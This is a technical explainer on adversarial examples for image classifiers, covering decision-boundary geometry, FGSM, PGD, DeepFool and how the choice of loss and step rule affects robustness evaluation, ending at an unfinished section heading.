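# Adversarial examples and the geometry of decision boundaries: why gradient steps overshoot or stall near a class boundary

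## Decision boundaries and the basic gradient steps

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and shifted its colour values by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled it a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

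A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 test set, consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions, each with one label, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. An adversarial example is a point that has been moved a short distance across the boundary, and an attack is an algorithm that searches for such a point. The attacker here is usually a researcher who is testing a network and has white-box access to it, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* as full knowledge of the network's structure and parameters. That knowledge is enough to compute gradients.

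Random noise is a poor substitute for a directed search because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

### Logits, margin and distance

For each class the network computes a score, the logit. A final operation, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the highest logit supplies the label. Write z_y for the logit of the correct class y. The margin is that logit minus the best of the others:

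m(x) = z_y − (highest zₖ among the classes k ≠ y)

If a picture of a cat gets logits of 7.0 for cat, 5.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck, its margin is 7.0 − 5.5 = 1.5. The classifier labels the picture correctly if the margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. If the margin is zero, the top two logits are tied and the picture is on the decision boundary.

For a linear model, we can compute the distance from an input to the boundary exactly. With two classes and logits that are weighted sums of the pixel values, the margin is also a weighted sum, m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and b is a constant. The boundary is the flat surface where m(x) = 0. Adding a change δ to the input changes the margin by w·δ, so an attacker looks for the smallest δ that satisfies w·δ = −m(x).

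"Smallest" depends on the ruler. In ordinary Euclidean length, the shortest route runs straight at the surface, along −w:

δ = −m(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length m(x) / ‖w‖₂

Here ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. Now suppose that only the largest change to any one pixel counts. If no pixel may move by more than t, the margin falls fastest when every pixel moves the full t against the sign of its weight, and the total fall is t times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the L1 norm, ‖w‖₁. Hence:

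δ = −(m(x) / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w), with largest single change m(x) / ‖w‖₁

For two pixels with weights 3 and 4 and a margin of 10, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the shortest path changes the pixels by −1.2 and −1.6. Under the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, the distance is 10/7, about 1.43, and both pixels decrease by that amount. Either change puts the input exactly on the boundary, where the scores tie. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015), which gives both formulas, therefore lengthens the final change by 2% to push the input across.

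With more than two classes, a linear model's region for label y has flat faces, each shared with another class k. The distance to the surface where y and k have equal scores is (z_y − zₖ) / ‖w_y − wₖ‖₂, and the smallest of these is the distance to the nearest boundary point. The class across that boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose that in the cat example the weight difference has norm 0.5 for dog and 3 for truck. The boundary with dog is then 1.5/0.5 = 3 away and the boundary with truck is 6/3 = 2 away, even though truck has a much lower score than dog.

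These formulas also explain why such tiny changes can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if a model has n inputs and weights of average size a, shifting every input by ε in the right direction moves the score by εan. For a fixed ε, the effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, which for an image is the number of pixels.

### Norms and budgets

The L2 norm of a change to an input is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A tester picks one norm and sets a budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make under that norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for the larger ImageNet photographs, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

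On a CIFAR-10 image, the L-infinity budget allows an attack to change all 3,072 values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps at once. The L2 budget of 0.5 allows it to change one value by half the brightness range, or every value by a little over 2 steps. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well above 0.5, and changing one value by half the brightness range far exceeds the L-infinity limit. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

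Both budgets are small enough that the true label should not change. They are also artificial, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real-world threats poorly. But they defend the limits as well-defined and consider it almost certain that a model that fails under them will also fail under more realistic threats.

### Two tasks for an attack

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack tries to do as much damage as it can within ε. "Damage" here means a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the network does worse on input x with correct label y; the usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to y. The task is:

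maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack has no budget and looks for the nearest wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

A fixed-budget attack can be turned into a minimum-norm attack by running it at different budgets and keeping the smallest that works. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack programs, does this with its fixed-budget attacks. The tasks still differ geometrically, because a fixed-budget attack can end anywhere in the wrong-label region, while a minimum-norm attack that ends well past the boundary overestimates the distance to it.

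### FGSM, its iterated form and PGD

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same 2014 paper:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one. The gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases, with the network's parameters held fixed. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1, or 0, so every pixel value moves by the full ε unless its gradient is exactly zero. This follows from the same linear argument as before. If the loss were linear, each pixel would contribute its gradient times its change, so the best choice under an L-infinity limit would be to change each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

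For a two-class linear model, the method is exact because it moves along the shortest L-infinity route to the boundary. It crosses the boundary whenever ε exceeds m(x) / ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For an L2 constraint, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding step as x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂, which keeps the gradient's proportions and rescales its length to ε.

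A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at x describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method; iterated FGSM is the same thing:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The subscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps, which is 10 when ε is 8. Dong and colleagues mention that T steps of size ε/T stay within the ε limit without clipping. A pixel then reaches that limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With longer steps and clipping, a pixel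 can reach the limit even if its gradient changes sign along the way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, looks almost the same:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the modified input to the nearest point of the allowed region around the original x. For an L-infinity budget, that region is a box and projection is clipping, so a pixel that began at 100 with a budget of 8 and reached 110 goes back to 108. For an L2 budget, the region is a ball, and projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. PGD is called "descent" because it descends on the negative loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. It starts from a random point in the region instead of from x, and Carlini and colleagues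 regard the two iterated methods as otherwise nearly identical.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in training. They choose a network's parameters to minimise the worst loss that any allowed change to the input can cause, and they use PGD to approximate that worst change. This method is called adversarial training.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of networks that classify pictures of clothing, used typical settings of 20 steps with α = 0.25ε. The steps total 5ε in a box only 2ε wide, so an attack can move in the wrong direction and still come back.

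### Overshoot and stall

None of these methods guarantees a wrong label, as Kurakin and colleagues say outright. Two kinds of failure matter most here.

A step overshoots when it goes past the boundary or the loss maximum it was aimed at. Suppose that, along a straight line away from a photograph, a classifier gives the right label for the first 3 brightness steps, the wrong label from 3 to 6, and the right label again after 6. FGSM with a budget of 8 along this line produces a correctly labelled image, even though a change of 4 would have caused a misclassification.

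Real networks can have this shape after catastrophic overfitting, a sudden breakdown during training on single-step adversarial examples in which the network still resists single-step attacks but loses its resistance to multi-step ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows slices through the input space of one such network. At the tenth pass over the training data, a large change along the FGSM direction found an adversarial example and a small one did not. By the fifteenth, the small change was more effective. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same pattern as a distorted boundary, where the model appears robust at the maximum change but fails at smaller ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that on some data sets a single sign step left some images correctly labelled even with a very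 large ε. This may be related, but a poor step direction could also produce it.

A stall is a run of steps that brings the input no closer to a wrong label. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel's value is 100.5, and the attack moves in whole steps of 1. At 100 the gradient points up, so the pixel goes to 101. At 101 the gradient points down, so the pixel returns to 100. If most pixels do this, the image alternates between two versions for as long as the attack runs, and the model may classify both correctly. Durgule compares the directions of successive gradients and treats a negative similarity as a sign of oscillation.

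Projection can also cause a stall. When a step pushes a pixel past the edge of its allowed range, projection puts it back, and once this happens to every pixel, the input stops moving. In a linear model this does no harm, because that corner of the box is the best point available. With a curved boundary, the attack may be stuck in the wrong corner, which is one reason to repeat it from several random starts. The attack can also stall when the network is very confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can then be nearly zero.

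### Robust accuracy and the cost of a failed search

Testers usually summarize all this as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack with a given budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for the 8/255 budget. The most robust model reached 75.28% and classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

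Evaluations aim to measure robust accuracy, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. This is generally intractable to compute. An attack tries only some of those changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed search is inconclusive. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have jumped over one or stalled before reaching it, and the tester counts the input as robust in either case. A badly set step size or too few iterations can therefore give a weak model a good score.

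Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, their strongest version found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%, because it searched the same models more effectively. Results also depend on the software used. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come to the best result of all the attacks they tested, and one of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one programming library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

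## Choosing the loss and the direction of a step

A gradient step depends on the loss that the attack climbs and the rule that turns the gradient of that loss into a change to the input. Attacks with an L-infinity budget usually use cross-entropy and the sign function. Cross-entropy can stall an attack that could easily reach the boundary, which makes the network look far more robust than it is. There is a separate dispute about the sign function, but it matters less for measuring robustness.

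### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

Take a classifier with two classes. Softmax gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so cross-entropy is

J = log(1 + e^(−m))

Differentiating with respect to the input gives

∇J = −∇m / (1 + e^m)

The direction is ideal, since the margin falls fastest along −∇m. The trouble is the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. On a confidently classified image it is tiny:

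| Margin m | Factor 1/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.5 |
| −5 (already misclassified) | 0.993 |

Suppose that the margin m falls by 1 for each unit of distance, and that the attacker takes raw gradient steps, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α∇J, with α = 1. Starting from m = 5, the attack needs roughly 150 steps to reach the boundary, including about 95 to lower the margin from 5 to 4 and only about 3 to lower it from 1 to 0. Starting from m = 20, it needs about 485 million steps. If the attacker instead takes gradient steps on −m, each step lowers the margin by 1, so the attack reaches the boundary from m = 5 in 5 steps.

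*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) points out that cross-entropy works well for bringing examples into their class region during training, but is generally a poor loss for pulling them out, because it is mostly flat inside that region. The paper adds that the common remedy is to normalise the gradient, which works as long as the gradient is not zero. With two classes, normalising the gradient or taking its sign removes the scalar factor by which the cross-entropy and margin gradients differ, so the two losses produce identical steps.

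However, rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. In single precision, the usual format, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 once the margin m passes about 17, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit becomes zero. Past a margin of about 104, e^(−m) is too small to store, so the whole gradient is zero. In half precision, this happens at a margin of about 17. The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose gradient has rounded to zero does not change, whatever the step size.

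### Dividing the logits

Dividing every logit by the same number greater than 1 preserves their order, so the predicted labels and decision boundaries stay the same, but the margin that enters the softmax shrinks. Croce and Hein used this to isolate the effect of rounding. They took a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy for each divisor, with a budget of 0.031 (close to 8/255). With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack achieved little. Rescaling the logits, with no other change, gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

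The network classifies 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it using cross-entropy on the full test set with the original logits. They tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and APGD, the part of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. All seven attacks left robust accuracy at 78.94%. They gave the same result because they all used a loss with no gradient, so the match did not confirm that the network was robust. A loss built directly on the margin lowered robust accuracy to about 40%.

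Networks can behave like this without being designed to. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary, undefended networks trained to tell marked from unmarked ballots. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes an even clearer failure, in which APGD on cross-entropy could not reduce one model's robust accuracy to 0% at a budget of 255/255, even after extensive tuning. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, including one from another class, so the fault had to be in the search. The researchers switched to a margin loss.

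### The margin loss and the difference-of-logits ratio

The margin loss, also called the Carlini–Wagner loss after the two researchers who used a version of it in a 2017 attack, is the margin with its sign reversed:

CW = (highest zₖ among the classes k ≠ y) − z_y = −m

The margin loss contains no softmax, so its gradient does not shrink as the network grows more confident. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) explains that the loss is negative when the network classifies an input correctly and zero or above when it makes an error.

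Cross-entropy has no such threshold once there are three or more classes. Suppose one allowed change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The predicted label is still right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. Another allowed change gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The predicted label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first change over the second and so miss the misclassification.

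*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example of this with an L2 budget of 0.8. The change (0, 0.8) maximises cross-entropy, but the classifier still labels the resulting point correctly. Moving the same distance diagonally, by about 0.57 in each coordinate, maximises the margin loss and produces an adversarial example.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 1,000 multiplies its gradient by 1,000, which changes the length of a raw step, and an extreme rescaling in the other direction could in principle push the gradient below what the computer can store. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

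DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat picture with logits of 7.0 for cat, 5.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck, DLR is −1.5/6.0 = −0.25. Adding a constant to all three logits, or multiplying them all by 1,000, does not change this value. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It needs at least three classes. The networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* have only two, so the paper uses just the numerator, which is the margin loss.

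The denominator has a cost, because it changes the direction of the step as well as its length. Write a for the margin and b for the gap between the correct logit and the third-highest. While the label is right, DLR is −a/b, and its gradient is

(a∇b − b∇a) / b²

Close to the boundary, a is small and the step lowers the margin, as it should. But if the second and third logits are nearly equal, so are a and b. The correct logit then cancels out of the expression, and the step mostly separates the two wrong classes from each other.

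How much these differences matter depends on the network. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, named after the researchers who published them. The last column gives the result of the full AutoAttack. The other results are from PGD with momentum, using 100 iterations, five restarts and a step size of a quarter of the budget.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | AutoAttack |
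|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 78.94 | 40.21 | 50.03 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 85.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.06 | 65.76 | 48.62 | 26.93 |
| Mądry | 44.81 | 45.77 | 46.30 | 44.04 |

Depending on the loss, the Pang network appears to be either among the most robust ever built or not robust at all. On the Wang and Zhang network, the robustness estimate is far too high with all three losses. On the Mądry network, which came from standard adversarial training, cross-entropy works slightly better than the other two. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy under the same attack was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its bad cases are milder. With the best attack for each loss, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained against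 L2 changes, the three losses differed only slightly.

Cross-entropy still has one clear use, which is attacking defences that add randomness to the network. With these defences, an image just past the boundary may get the right label on the next run. Maximising cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which moves the image further past the boundary. On all nine randomised models in the same study, attacks using cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than attacks using DLR.

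### Several wrong classes

With many classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the directions towards each wrong class, and the weights are the probabilities:

∇J = Σ pₖ ∇(zₖ − z_y), summed over the classes k ≠ y

The margin loss uses only the direction towards the class currently in second place. Both this loss and cross-entropy can lead to the wrong part of the boundary. In the cat example, dog has the second-highest logit, but its boundary is 3 units away, while the boundary with truck is only 2 away. Suppose the L2 budget is 2.5 and the two directions are at right angles. An attack aimed at truck from the start would succeed. The margin loss instead moves the image 2.5 units towards dog, where the margin is still 0.25, so the attack fails. Cross-entropy also fails, because dog's probability is 90 times that of truck. Even though the truck score changes six times faster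 per unit of distance, the pull towards dog is 15 times stronger.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, tested PGD on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, counting only inputs for which an adversarial example existed. Ordinary PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the rate fell to 92.39%.

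Their remedy, MultiTargeted, picks a different wrong class t at each restart and takes gradient steps to increase z_t − z_y. For a linear model and a convex allowed region, such as the usual box or ball, one restart per wrong class is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues say one can construct cases where ordinary PGD does better.

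Aiming at particular classes usually helps. Croce and Hein compared a targeted form of DLR, run once against each of nine wrong classes, with the untargeted form run from five random starts. The targeted form was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR and ImageNet images, in one case by 12.5 points. Some of that advantage may come from having nine runs instead of five. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the untargeted form was usually slightly stronger.

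### Rescaled cross-entropy

A more recent approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier loss, MIFPE, which divides all logits by the gap between the top two before each step and treats that divisor as a constant. The margin that enters the softmax is then always 1, as long as the model still predicts the correct label. With two classes, the factor in front of ∇m becomes 0.269/m. At m = 20 this is about 0.013, compared with two billionths without the rescaling.

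Yu and colleagues derive the scaling that maximizes this factor and recompute it at every step. For two classes, the best scaled margin is about 1.28, and the factor rises only from 0.269/m to 0.278/m. That fits their results, in which the refined loss never improved on MIFPE by more than 0.19 points.

The gain over plain cross-entropy was larger. In 100-step attacks on 30 networks, the refined loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 29 and 0.01 points higher on the other. It cut estimated robust accuracy on the Atzmon network from 79.12% to 40.12%, but the improvement was under 4 points everywhere else. The plain margin loss was less consistent and was weaker than cross-entropy on 12 of the 30 networks, though always by less than a point.

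Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors, which is convincing for the Atzmon network but doubtful for the rest. The margin loss contains no exponentials and so avoids the softmax's rounding problem, yet the rescaled loss outperformed it on 29 of the 30 networks, all but the Atzmon network. A likelier reason is that rescaling changes the weights pₖ in the sum above and therefore the direction of the step. Dividing large logits by a constant spreads the probability more evenly over the wrong classes, so the attack does not focus as early on the class in second place.

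### Sign, normalised and raw steps

After choosing a loss, the attacker must turn its gradient g into a step. The argument behind FGSM shows that, for a linear loss, the step ε · sign(g) raises the loss the most under an L-infinity budget of ε, by ε‖g‖₁. For the same loss under an L2 budget of ε, the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂.

Attacks in the literature use three kinds of step. D stands for the number of input values:

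| Step | Change to the input | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | α∇J | α‖∇J‖₂ |
| Normalised | α∇J / ‖∇J‖₂ | α |
| Sign | α · sign(∇J) | α√D, if no entry of the gradient is zero |

A sign step that uses the whole 8/255 budget on a CIFAR-10 image has length α√D = 1.74, as mentioned earlier. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image with a budget of 4/255, the length is about 6.1.

A sign step also points away from the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the cosine of the angle between them as

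cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂)

For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign vector is (1, 1), and the angle between the two is 33.7°. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, the angle is about 37° for large D. If a few pixels dominate and the rest have tiny but non-zero gradients, the angle approaches 90°.

Whether the angle between the sign step and the gradient is a defect depends on the norm. Per unit of Euclidean distance, a sign step at 37° to the gradient raises a linear loss only 80% as much as a step along the gradient. But an L-infinity budget does not limit Euclidean distance. To fit that budget, a single step along the gradient has to be scaled so that its largest entry equals ε, and most pixels then hardly change. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, such a step on a CIFAR-10 image raises the loss about a third as much as the sign step.

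Normalised and sign steps avoid the tiny updates that cross-entropy produces at large margins, because their length is the same at m = 20 as at m = 0. However, they discard the gradient's length, which is sometimes useful. Near a smooth maximum of the loss the gradient shrinks, so raw steps get shorter, whereas fixed-length steps go past the maximum and can cycle around it. The length of the margin's gradient is also the rate at which the margin falls per unit distance in the steepest direction, so dividing the margin by it estimates the distance to the boundary.

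Raw steps on cross-entropy do not help an attacker stop at the boundary, though, because the factor 1/(1 + e^m) makes them short far from the boundary and long close to it.

### The case against the sign

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that taking the sign of a pixel's gradient is the same as dividing that gradient by its absolute value. PGD is therefore gradient ascent in which each pixel has its own step size, set only by the current gradient. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the one that affects it most, and on some simple convex problems such steps never converge.

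They replace the current gradient in the divisor with an average over all the steps so far, which turns the attack into AdaGrad, an established optimisation method. On undefended ImageNet networks, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded against the attacked network 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for iterated FGSM. The success rate of the same images against other networks, known as transfer, rose by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

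Tao and colleagues also prove that a version with momentum converges, assuming the loss is concave within the budget, which rules out separate local peaks. That assumption fails even for a linear classifier. Gowal and colleagues observe that cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex in the input of such a classifier, and that the end point of gradient ascent depends on where it starts. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of its corners, and sign steps lead to corners.

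Cheng and colleagues object to the angle between the sign vector and the gradient. Their method rescales the gradient to the Euclidean length of the sign vector, α√D, adds it to the image and clips the result. They tested it on ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the source network, a budget of 16 brightness levels and ten steps. Iterated FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 29.4% of images, and the rescaled gradient fooled it on 41.9%. A variant with an adjustable scale reached 48.7%, but they chose the scale using success rates on the same kind of target networks, so some of that gain may come from tuning. When they added momentum, the rescaled gradient did not noticeably improve success rates against ordinary networks.

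These are substantial gains for an attacker who cannot see the target network. They are of little use for deciding how to measure robustness with full access, because both kinds of step already fooled the source network on almost every image. There is also no theoretical reason to expect rescaled steps to do better with full access, at least when the loss is nearly linear. If the gradient is constant, ten sign steps of ε/10 reach the corner of the box where the loss is highest. Ten rescaled steps leave pixels with smaller gradients short of their limits and, if the gradients are normally distributed, raise the loss by only about 86% as much.

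### A test on robust networks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide the more relevant evidence in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, because they attacked adversarially trained networks and had full access to them. They compared sign steps with two kinds of raw step. The plain kind adds α∇J and clips the result to the budget each time. Their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped record of the change and clips only the copy fed to the network.

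Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the unclipped record for one pixel is 20, so the network receives a change of 8. If the next gradient step subtracts 3, the record falls to 17 and the network still receives 8. The plain method stores only the clipped change, so the same step would reduce it from 8 to 5, however strongly the earlier gradients had pushed the pixel.

In seven-step attacks, plain raw steps were weaker than sign steps in 15 of 19 combinations of network and budget. In the worst case, they left robust accuracy at 19.11%, compared with 14.19% for sign steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to pixels that hardly move. On one CIFAR-10 network, 86.9% of pixel values had reached the edge of the budget after seven sign steps, compared with 59.1% after seven plain raw steps, and many of the others had barely changed. They support this explanation with a theorem for a network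 with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, which gives an upper bound on the gain in loss that rises with the size of the changes. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not show that larger changes produce larger gains.

RGD did better than sign steps in 17 of the 19 combinations and tied in the other two. The largest difference was 1.15 points. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, reports that RGD "consistently outperforms PGD across various settings", which is fair as to the direction of the results but leaves out their size. On the CIFAR-10 network just mentioned, the lead also shrank quickly:

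| Robust accuracy (%) | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.51 | 46.74 | 43.19 |
| Plain raw steps | 58.74 | 46.70 | 44.54 |
| RGD | 55.65 | 45.14 | 42.88 |

It is also unclear whether RGD's advantage comes from dropping the sign. RGD differs from PGD both in using raw gradients and in keeping an unclipped record, a running sum of all the gradients so far, which is similar to momentum. Removing the sign without adding the record usually made the attack weaker, so much of the improvement comes from the record.

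The difference nearly disappears in a thorough evaluation. Yang and colleagues replaced the first two steps of a 100-step APGD attack with RGD steps and tested 11 networks. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points, and in one case not at all. By comparison, the choice of loss changed the result on the Atzmon network by almost 39 points. RGD's gains are larger in transfer, as are those of Cheng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 79.66% of its images fooled DenseNet-121, compared with 65.74% of images made with sign steps.

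Using the sign of the gradient also makes the step size easier to choose. The step is in the same units as the budget, so a fraction of ε is usually a roughly right starting point. Yang and colleagues searched between 0.2ε and 2ε for sign steps. For raw steps they had to search from 1 to 30,000 and beyond, because gradients with respect to pixels are so small. With cross-entropy, a single raw step size must also work for images whose gradients differ enormously in length, because the factor 1/(1 + e^m) is about 75 times larger at the boundary than at a margin of 5.

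Gowal and colleagues tried Adam as a compromise. This standard optimiser divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Its first step is almost exactly a sign step, and later steps shorten for pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. They found Adam the most consistent overall and less sensitive to the step size. The plain sign was still more efficient on some networks, such as those with sigmoid activations, whose output flattens for large inputs.

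## Predicting the distance to the boundary from one gradient

The margin divided by the norm of its gradient estimates the distance to the boundary, and the estimate is exact for a linear classifier. DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses this estimate as the length of every step, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

### DeepFool's step

With two classes, DeepFool repeats this update until the label changes:

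xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − m(xₜ) · ∇m(xₜ) / ‖∇m(xₜ)‖₂²

If the margin is 6 and the gradient's norm is 2, the step has length 3. Suppose the margin at the new point is 0.5 instead of 0, and the norm there is 1. The point is still classified correctly, so DeepFool takes another step, of length 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is Newton's method. For a function of one variable, Newton's method follows the tangent line to where it reaches zero, then repeats with a new tangent at that point. DeepFool does the same for the equation m(x) = 0, which has thousands of unknowns. The linearised equation therefore has a plane of solutions, and DeepFool moves to the nearest one.

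Which solution is nearest depends on the norm. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, derive the step for three norms:

| Norm | Change to the input | Length in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | −m∇m / ‖∇m‖₂² | m / ‖∇m‖₂ |
| L-infinity | −m · sign(∇m) / ‖∇m‖₁ | m / ‖∇m‖₁ |
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | only the pixel with the steepest slope changes | m / (largest absolute entry of ∇m) |

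In the earlier example with weights 3 and 4 and a margin of 10, the L1 step lowers the second pixel by 2.5 and leaves the first unchanged.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the estimate (z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖₂ for every wrong class k and steps to the linearised boundary with the smallest estimate. In the cat example, it would step toward the truck boundary, which is nearer, whereas gradient steps on cross-entropy or the margin loss move toward dog. DeepFool recomputes all the estimates after each step, so the target class can change from one step to the next.

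The comparison needs a gradient for every class. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) estimate that it takes 2CK passes through the network for C classes and K steps. With K at about 3, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet require about 6,000 passes. The attack library CleverHans therefore considers only the ten highest-scoring classes by default, the original label and nine rivals. This usually saves a lot of computation and does little harm, though it can miss a near but low-scoring class such as truck.

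CleverHans linearises the logits. Linearising the probabilities would give a different predicted distance, even though the boundary is the same, because a Newton step depends on the function's value and gradient at the current point. With two classes and a logit margin m, the gap between the probabilities is tanh(m/2), and a Newton step on that gap has length sinh(m) / ‖∇m‖₂ instead of m / ‖∇m‖₂. At m = 5, sinh(m) is about 74, so on a linear classifier, where the logits give exactly the right distance, the probabilities give one about 15 times too long.

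### The error of one step

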